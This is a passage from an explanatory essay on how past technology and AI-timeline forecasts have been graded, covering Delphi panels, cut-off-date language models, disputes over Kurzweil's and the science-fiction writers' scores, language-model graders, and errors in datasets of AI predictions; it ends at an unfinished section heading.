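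The dates also depended on wording. The science panel's first median date for the widespread use of drugs that change the personality was 2050. After Gordon and Helmer clarified the question and passed on the experts' reasons, the median moved to 2000 and then to 1983. They could not tell how much of the change came from the new wording, partly because the members of the panel also changed.

The report also lists ideas that surprised its authors, including the symbiosis of people and machines, computers as "colleagues" rather than servants, and the possibility that automation would cause serious social upheaval. They admitted that different ideas might have surprised other people, but two people's surprise in 1964 is still better evidence of a prediction's difficulty than a rating made sixty years later.

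The panels have limits as a baseline. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, and each panel returned only about 14 or 15 questionnaires per round. Showing people the majority view also encourages them to agree with it. Experts in automation may also have been more optimistic than other engineers, for the same reasons that AI researchers are optimistic about AI. A grader should check whether a second source from the same years gives a similar answer. For forecasts made around 1970, a grader can use Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists.

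### Language models that stop at a date

Most early predictions have no matching survey. Researchers have recently begun to build language models trained only on text from before a cut-off date, which might show how surprising a forecast was to readers of the time. An ordinary model cannot do this reliably, even when told to answer as if it were 1957. Its training on later text can still influence its answers, just as what Fischhoff's students had read influenced their judgments when they tried to ignore it. Some grading projects use ordinary models as graders, which have the same problem.

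Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described a model with 13 billion parameters that they had trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found the text. A language model assigns a probability p to a piece of text, and the surprise in bits is

−log₂ p.

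A passage with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Levine and colleagues divided the total surprise by the length of the text to compare long and short descriptions. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The measure responds to wording as well as to events, so applying it to forecasts would take some care. A model trained on 1930 text would assign a low probability to a sentence about a "digital computer", even one saying that such computers will never play chess. A grader should therefore compare pairs of sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "a machine will beat the champion" and "a machine will not beat the champion".

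Leakage is a serious problem. Old books can contain modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date, so later facts get into the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection, but an earlier version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would make a correct forecast look less surprising than it was.

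Making the model usable can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to produce practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. The version from before this training is safer for grading. Separately, scanning errors make training less efficient. In the team's tests, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as using human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised the figure to 70 per cent.

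Other teams have chosen later dates. Researchers at the University of Zurich are building Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models. According to daily.dev, their cut-offs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1946 cut-off is close to when Wiener began his public warnings, but eleven years too early for Simon's chess forecast. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to then. The same law makes it harder to collect text for a model with a 1957 cut-off.

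Finance researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether a model could have predicted past markets. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text from before a given date. Such models have usually performed much worse than ordinary ones, but in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that larger models and more data narrow the gap substantially.

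Even with a perfect cut-off, a model could not stand in for a panel of experts. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that talkie's output cast doubt on a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Talkie's training text mixes newspapers, novels, patents and law reports, so its answers may reflect popular writing more than the views of engineers. Like any archive, the training text also under-represents people who expected little from machines.

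None of these teams appears to have used a model to grade early forecasts about thinking machines. Someone could first test the idea against Gordon and Helmer's report by training a model on text up to 1963 and having it rank the developments on the panels' lists from most to least expected. If that ranking does not roughly follow the order of the experts' median dates, graders have little reason to trust the model's ratings of Simon's or Good's predictions.

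## How grading projects scored Kurzweil, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Published estimates of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7 to 86 per cent. The graders disagreed about what counts as one prediction, how much error to forgive and how to add up the verdicts, even though most of his predictions had dates and should have been easier to grade than Good's or Wiener's. These grading choices also affect the scores of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers who published predictions in the same decades as Simon and Wiener.

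### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86 per cent correct. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the score would be 78 per cent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis helped to spread the higher figure.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) described an independent test of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two internet forums. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated between 10 and 172 of them on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false). They produced 531 ratings, about three per statement.

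Armstrong gave the volunteers written rules, including these:

- The deadline is 2011, not 2009. Armstrong allowed two extra years because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.
- A prediction counts only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.
- Ambiguous statements get no benefit of the doubt.
- Trivial predictions count in full, so "Computers will get faster" is true.

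The rule about profit helps guard against hindsight by excluding predictions whose meaning became clear only afterwards. The rule about trivial predictions keeps the grading simple, but it makes the score a measure of accuracy rather than skill. Armstrong let the volunteers decide how to interpret words such as "routinely", so some of their disagreements were about what words meant rather than about technology.

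In a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Armstrong reported that 42 per cent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, so that the busiest did not dominate, made very little difference. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Its members had almost the same instructions but could choose which statements to rate, which may explain part of the gap.

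Splitting the text into statements also affected the score. Kurzweil wrote that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and that local roads were "still predominantly conventional". One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one success out of two, although almost anyone in 1999 could have predicted the second. If Armstrong had kept them as one prediction, Kurzweil would have had none out of one.

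Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that getting even 30 per cent right was much better than chance, since the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. That is plausible, but he did not calculate what chance would give or collect other people's forecasts from 1999. One reader remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would make a good baseline, because their owners wrote the notes before anyone knew the outcomes.

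### Two ways to add up votes

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Armstrong asked them to judge the statements against the world of 2019, not 2020. The distinction mattered because the pandemic had just moved most meetings and lessons online, as Kurzweil had predicted.

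The results were much worse than for 2009. About 12 per cent of the ratings were "true", another 12 per cent "weakly true", and more than half "false". The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked them all false. The statement they found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, summarised this as 52 per cent of the predictions being flatly false. Dan Luu objected that the percentages describe votes, not predictions. He found that only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating closer to "true" than to "weakly true". That is 3 per cent, a quarter of the pooled figure.

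An invented example shows how the two methods diverge. Suppose five graders rate four predictions, using 1 for true and 5 for false:

| Prediction | Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2.6 | 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| D | 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 5 |

Pooling the votes gives 40 per cent, because eight of the 20 are "true". Averaging the votes for each prediction gives 25 per cent, because only prediction A's average rounds to "true". No prediction's average rounds to "false", even though six of the 20 votes are "false" and three of the five graders gave D that grade. Whenever graders disagree, averaging moves the result towards the middle of the scale. The median does this less, and here it gives one prediction each for true, weakly true, weakly false and false.

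In the real ratings, more than half of the votes were "false", but only 32 of the 105 predictions (30 per cent) had an average that rounded to "false". Another 70 fell between "false" and "true". Luu's figure of 3 per cent is therefore correct as the share of predictions that the volunteers agreed were true, but it doesn't mean they thought Kurzweil was wrong 97 per cent of the time.

Luu also argued that pooled votes are meaningless because the volunteers could skip statements. This is a good objection to the 2013 data, in which one person supplied almost a third of the ratings. It matters less for the 2020 data, because the average volunteer rated 91 of the 105 statements. Four volunteers had skipped some, and the percentages stayed the same to two significant figures when Armstrong removed those volunteers from the data.

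His other complaint was about the raters. Armstrong drew many volunteers from LessWrong, a forum whose readers take a strong interest in AI, and did not check their answers. Such readers might be too kind to Kurzweil because they share his interests or, as one commenter suggested, too harsh if they hadn't heard of the latest products. The ratings alone cannot show which bias was larger.

### Luu's strict count

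Luu did his own grading in 2022, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their reputation for accuracy. For Kurzweil, he used the bulleted list of predictions that was on Wikipedia when Diamandis cited it in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu graded each item as worded and left out those he thought undefined, such as claims that computers would match the brain in calculations per second. He found 4 correct out of 59, or 7 per cent. Including three more that could arguably count as correct raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent.

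Luu's strictest rule was that every part of a compound prediction had to come true. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books" for 2009, and Luu marked this false because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He also marked false the 2019 prediction that "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use", because neural networks were in very wide use by then but genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection, were not. Either could easily have come true without the other, so it would be fairer to count two predictions and give Kurzweil credit for one.

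Luu's strictness didn't always lower Kurzweil's score. Luu gave him full marks for predicting that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse, even though Luu found the prediction boring. The list of predictions left out Kurzweil's correct forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and his failed forecast that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

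| Graders | Material | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86%, or 78% without near misses |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 of the same statements | 30% of ratings |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24% of ratings |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 items from Wikipedia's list | 7% |

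The volunteers' figures include "weakly true" ratings, which Luu would count as wrong. The volunteers also graded different predictions from those Luu graded, so this table can't show how much of the gap between 42 and 7 per cent comes from strictness. Luu's treatment of Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine gradable predictions about software in 2004, is a better guide because the same grader scored the same predictions in two ways. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50 per cent) on the exact wording and between 7 and 8 out of 9 (78 to 89 per cent) for being right about the general direction.

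Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, reported winning all 23 of his resolved bets. Caplan waited for other people to make rash claims and then bet against them, so his record shows good judgement about which bets to accept but gives little evidence of whether he can foresee large changes. Luu added Yegge, Caplan and the leaders of Microsoft from memory, because everyone he had graded from Wikipedia's list had done badly and he wanted some accurate forecasters for comparison. He admitted that this could bias his conclusions about why some people forecast well.

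Forecasters who grade themselves can be stricter or more lenient than other graders. Yegge, for example, thought readers of Luu's assessment had scored him too generously. But Luu cites another futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most commenters on the same list gave him 0 or 1.

### Arb's study of three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions by people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and chose them. One reader objected that writers whose imagined futures had aged badly might have lost their place among the three, so the choice could still favor accurate writers. Even so, it was much better than picking authors for their famous successes.

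Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded for Arb that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" at prediction. The team collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. It searched the files with software and by eye for predictions about technology, which contractors helped to score.

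The graders gave each prediction one of three verdicts: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also recorded whether the prediction concerned technology alone or the effects of technology on the economy or culture. Most predictions had no clear date. Arb usually gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, so some verdicts depend on a deadline the author never set.

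The last rating was difficulty, on a scale of 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if it was the consensus of experts, and 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend. It scored 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if it was "prescient, no trend to go off".

Karnofsky's summary covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
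|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Share right, technology alone | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Share right, difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% | 58% | 6% |
| Right among difficult, dated predictions about technology | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

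Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Excluding purely technological predictions, Asimov got 12 out of 37 right (32 per cent), compared with 73 per cent on technology alone. Clarke's rate drops to 40 per cent and Heinlein's to 19 per cent. This matters for early writers on thinking machines because many of their claims, including most of Wiener's, were about how machines would affect society.

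Asimov's high score in the strictest category rests on only six predictions. Someone with an even chance of being right on each would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time. His individual successes are better evidence. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". He also correctly predicted that "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars". He was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

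The difficulty ratings are less reliable. If they measured how unlikely a prediction had seemed, authors should have done worse on the difficult ones, but Clarke did better on them than he did overall. The wording of the top level may partly explain this, since nobody would naturally call a failed prediction "prescient". The graders did give high difficulty ratings to 16 of Heinlein's failures, so they were not only rewarding success. But Karnofsky disagreed with them about Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered its difficulty from 4 to 3, while Karnofsky found it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that stayed at 4.

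Heinlein's predictions show how a prolific author can easily get some predictions right. He predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. This impressed Karnofsky until he found another passage in which Heinlein wrote that "Cancer, the common cold, and tooth decay will all be conquered". An author who makes both predictions is certain to get one right. Heinlein also correctly predicted that nobody would travel through time.

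### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's reply

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. He judged their combined record to be "fine", about as good as a thoughtful person would manage at an unfamiliar task. He admitted that there was no clear numerical standard for this verdict, which depends on how hard the predictions seem in hindsight.

He also drew on Albright's 2002 assessment of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and the professional futurist Anthony J. Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics). Albright found about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser interpreted the book as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence and called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thought a 45 per cent success rate on interesting predictions was respectable, even if the two had been far too sure of themselves.

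The Brier score shows how much difference that confidence makes. If Kahn and Wiener were 90 per cent sure of every forecast and 45 per cent came true, their average score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. At 95 per cent confidence it is 0.50. Both are far worse than the baseline of 0.25, which anyone could get by giving every forecast a 50 per cent chance. The same forecasts would have roughly matched that baseline if stated with 45 per cent confidence. Karnofsky can still credit Kahn and Wiener with interesting ideas, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they would be right.

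Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up the writers' scores, first by leaving out Arb's middle category, which included near misses that should have counted as misses. Arb did not separate near misses from ambiguous cases, so the exact effect is unknown, but the table above gives its limits. Even if every case in the middle category was a miss, Asimov's rate would fall only from 44 to 35 per cent. Luu accepted that all three writers would, even with this correction, still score well above the futurists he had graded.

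Luu's second, more serious complaint was that Arb had marked some passages "unambiguously right" that Luu didn't consider predictions at all. These included a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu also refused to grade claims that an existing trend, such as the growing harm from pollution, would become somewhat more important.

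He was right to exclude the questions, because no outcome could make them false. Predictions that something "may well" happen are harder to score, since the phrase suggests a fairly high probability and not just a possibility. A grader could turn the phrase into a number and calculate a Brier score, but should not give the prediction the same mark as a flat statement that something will happen. Predictions that a trend will continue can be false, so he should have included them with a low difficulty rating.

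Luu did not count how many of Arb's verdicts had these faults. Arb marked 171 predictions right and 218 wrong across the three writers, a combined success rate of 44 per cent. If a quarter of the successes were not real predictions, removing them would lower the rate to 37 per cent. That would weaken Karnofsky's case but leave the writers far above Kurzweil's 7 per cent.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about rules

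Arb offered to pay readers for each error that led it to change its data. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a "giant radar net" run by "a multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this correct, partly because autopilots exist. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control of every aircraft, which nobody has built. Arb's data collector agreed, changed the verdict to "ambiguous" and offered the reader $10. The reader would have called the prediction a complete miss, which seems right given Heinlein's wording.

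The same reader questioned the verdict on Heinlein's remark that space travel was "breathing down our necks". Arb had marked it wrong, but Sputnik flew only eight years later. The data collector replied that the surrounding passage imagines an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. After finding a copy of the book, the reader conceded that the context favoured Arb's interpretation. Further reading can resolve disputes like this one, but it cannot settle what a grader ought to forgive:

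| Dispute | Type | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Were 12% of Kurzweil's 2019 predictions true? | Fact | The ratings: 12% of votes were "true", but only 3 predictions had an average that rounded to "true" |
| Who rated all 172 statements about 2009? | Fact | Luu credits Armstrong, but Armstrong thanks a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer |
| Did Heinlein mean space travel for everyone? | Fact about meaning | The rest of the passage |
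| Is a near miss wrong? | Rule | Nothing, so publish both scores |
| Does one false part make a compound prediction false? | Rule | Nothing, but graders can choose the rule in advance |
| Can "may well" be unambiguously right? | Rule | Nothing, but a probability avoids the problem |
| Is 45% a good record? | Missing baseline | Forecasts that other people made at the time |

Karnofsky and Luu mostly disagree about rules and baselines. Better data on what happened would change a few verdicts on individual predictions but would not bring the two much closer to agreement. A baseline of what educated people expected in 1964 would help more. If they would have accepted most of Asimov's correct predictions and rejected most of his wrong ones, his record would be unremarkable.

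### Language models as graders

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the texts. Few people would spend that long on a minor writer, so several researchers have tried using language models to do the reading and grading.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer (2025) tested automated scoring for Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools. He gave OpenAI's models one article Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star* and asked them to extract its predictions about technology and score them on Arb's three-level scale. He had planned to use a *New York Times* article, but the software kept blocking his requests.

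The number of predictions the models found in the article varied between runs. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A newer model, o1, found from 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reported, Arb listed 14 predictions and the model listed 15. Ten of Arb's predictions matched one of the model's, and seven of those ten had the same score.

The model missed four predictions, some because of differences in definition. It left out two about birth rates, perhaps because it did not consider them technological, and it may have merged two about space with similar predictions. Human graders had the same problem with Kurzweil's predictions about roads. A model that merges predictions on one run and splits them on the next will give the same author different scores, even if it judges every outcome correctly.

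The agreement on scores is weak evidence. With only ten cases, seven agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, then measured how close they were on the same article. A fair test would need articles that he had not used to adjust the instructions. Arb's report had been public since 2022, so the model's training data might have included some of the answers. Spicer presented the work as a proof of concept. Both models are now old, so current ones may be more consistent.

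Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, described a much larger grading project in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He collected the 30 articles on the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum, for each day of December 2015, and sent all 930 with their comments to GPT 5.1 Thinking. This cost about $58 and took about an hour. According to the project page, *HN Time Capsule*, the model could also use a web browser to find out what had happened since.

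This solves one of the problems of survivorship, because the model read whole discussions, including the dull comments, instead of relying on what people remembered. But Karpathy's instructions lack most of the safeguards that Armstrong gave his volunteers. Karpathy told the model to use "our benefit of hindsight", to name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and to grade people from A+ to F. He didn't define a prediction or explain how to treat an ambiguous one. The model also had to name a prescient comment in every discussion, even where nobody had made a forecast.

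The project's *Hall of Fame* ranks commenters by their average grade, which reflects good technical judgement as well as foresight. One A+ went to a comment that was "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity", which describes the programming language as it was in 2015. Another went to a comment predicting that Go would probably adopt a feature it lacked. Both grades count equally towards a commenter's average. Karpathy did not describe any comparison with human graders.

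The later *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) has a better rule for ambiguity. Its human grader assessed Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay about the future of AI. Where the essay was unclear, the grader used the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, "not the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". The grader disclosed that this rule influenced the only "Wrong" verdict. Karpathy could have added a similar rule to his instructions in one sentence.

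### What agreement with people proves

Researchers often defend a language model's grades by showing that they match people's. High agreement can mislead when most predictions have the same outcome. Luu marked 55 of Kurzweil's 59 predictions as wrong, so a program that marked them all as wrong without reading them would agree with Luu 93 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict, then

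κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that marks every prediction as wrong gets 0, because its 93 per cent agreement with Luu is what chance would produce.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes two language models that judged whether forecasts of research topics had come true. They agreed 95.0 per cent of the time on one set of forecasts, with a kappa of 0.54, and 89.4 per cent of the time on another, with a slightly higher kappa of 0.59. Most of the possible matches were negative, which inflated the raw agreement. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 89 per cent agreement on the first set and 74 per cent on the second.

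Changing the judge also changed the results. The share of cases with a success among the top five forecasts rose from 76 to 82 per cent for one forecasting system and fell from 53 to 50 per cent for another. Some of the second judge's runs had failed, so differences in judgement may not explain all of the change. Still, a project that grades with a single model should at least repeat the grading with another.

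A comparison with people can also accidentally favour the model. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) used language models to judge language models' responses for historical revisionism. To check the judges, five people rated 30 of the responses. The people agreed with each other at 0.56, corrected for chance, while the majority vote of the model judges agreed with the human majority at 0.72. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were at least as consistent as human raters.

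Majority votes are less erratic than individual ones. Suppose that five people each judge a true-or-false question correctly 75 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Their majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, so a sixth, equally accurate person will agree with it about 70 per cent of the time. Comparing that 70 per cent with the 62.5 per cent would make the sixth person seem more reliable than the rest. It would be fairer to compare one model and one person, each against the majority of the other people.

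Even a fair comparison shows only that a model can imitate a particular group of graders. If Arb's contractors gave full marks to predictions hedged with "may well", a model that matched them would too, and Luu would reject both sets of grades. People and models may also agree partly because they share hindsight bias.

A more informative test would have a model grade passages it had not seen, first by Luu's rules and then by Arb's, and compare its grades with those of people who had applied the same rules. If the model reproduced both sets of grades, researchers could use it to measure how much an author's score depends on the rules, for far less money than hiring two teams. People would still need to check what the author meant and whether the predicted events happened.

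## What the datasets of past AI timelines show

Datasets of AI timelines collect many people's predictions of a single event, the arrival of human-level AI, whereas the projects that graded Kurzweil and Asimov each covered one author's predictions on many subjects. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned the best-known dataset from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. They searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

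AI Impacts later cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, predictions that were not about general AI, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also removed survey results that the original list had counted as one person's prediction, and added a few predictions that the search had missed. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that Donald Michie's 1972 survey had apparently been entered twice, once credited to two other researchers.

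Cleaning the data hardly changed the typical date. The median of Armstrong's single-year dates stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts' minimum probable years have a median of 2037 and a mean of 2067. A few very distant dates pull the mean up, so the median is the better summary.

### The findings of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala used the original 95 predictions to test two popular beliefs about AI forecasts. One is that forecasters always predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. A forecaster who gives such a date can claim to be working on something important, but will probably have retired before anyone can show the date was wrong. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They called the expert figure weak evidence for the belief.

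Other researchers have since stated the finding more strongly. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks. But the finding covered only a third of the forecasts, and predicting the same wait at different dates isn't necessarily a mistake. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, someone who thought in 1970 that it was about twenty years away should still think in 1990 that it is about twenty years away, unless they have learned something besides the fact that it hasn't happened.

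The other belief is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* formulated in 2007. It holds that AI experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of it. If the gaps between the predicted date and the expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have fallen that close by chance. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait. If forecasters tended to predict AI for the end of their own lives, older ones would have given much shorter waits, so this belief is probably false.

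Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. They concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an "AI expert" for predicting dates.

### The column that did not record expertise

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column did record how each person had reached a prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not, the same as the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread the column.

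The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote about Shakey, was in the expert group. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. This overlap would make the two groups look more alike, although Grace found that the repeated names made up only a little over 10 per cent of the data.

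Armstrong then calculated new figures for four groups, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. The last column adds AI Impacts' median dates for forecasts made since 2000:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
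| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups no longer look the same. Armstrong thought that all of them except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, but this is doubtful for AI researchers who didn't work on artificial general intelligence, because they were almost as likely to choose a date more than 75 years away.

The groups are also so small that even the difference between 54 and 27 per cent could be chance. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which would mean the 13 per cent for "others" is one forecast out of eight.

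Correcting the error shows that AI researchers and outsiders gave different dates, but we can't tell which group was more accurate until the outcome is known. One of the original reasons for doubting the experts still holds. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of those dates must be badly wrong, whoever counts as an expert.

### Why failed forecasts are short

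Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole dataset with the 15 predictions that had already failed. The waiting times had a similar spread in both sets, which suggested to them that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains what is wrong with this comparison. A forecast for ten years ahead can fail after ten years, but a forecast for thirty years ahead has to wait thirty. At any moment, the failed forecasts therefore include too many short ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that a grader checks at the end of 2010, when no such AI exists:

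| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |
| Share of all forecasts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of failed forecasts | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Forecasters in this example behaved exactly the same way in all three years, but the failed forecasts had an average horizon of 17 years, compared with 20 years for all forecasts.

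If the failed forecasts and the full set look alike, recent forecasters must be forecasting differently from earlier ones. Suppose each cell in the table stands for ten people, and a new group makes forecasts in 2010. For the full set to match the failed forecasts, the new group would need at least 90 people, with 60 predicting AI in ten years, 30 in twenty and none in thirty. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala noticed is therefore evidence against their conclusion.

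It is weak evidence, though, because 15 forecasts are too few to show the shape of a distribution. If half of all failed forecasts were for ten years ahead, the share in a sample of 15 could easily be anywhere from 37 to 63 per cent. AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found them much alike. The share of forecasts that expected AI within a given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so this similarity doesn't show much about long-term habits either.

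A fair test of past forecasters would take every forecast from one period and wait until nearly all of them had come due. In the table, only the forecasts from 1980 meet that condition by 2010. The oldest forecasts in the real dataset also meet it, but there are very few of them.

### Six early forecasts

The cleaned dataset has only six predictions from before 1980. All six expected AI sooner than the dataset's median wait of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would have done so only 1.6 per cent of the time.

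That figure holds only if the six reached their views independently, which is unlikely. According to Muehlhauser, five of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a small group who knew one another's work. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The six forecasts are therefore good evidence that a few prominent people were optimistic, but not that their whole field was.

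The next twenty years have even fewer forecasts. Muehlhauser counts only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the point where machines might match the brain. A grader therefore can't use this dataset to find out whether most AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s grew more cautious.

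### Michie's survey of 1972

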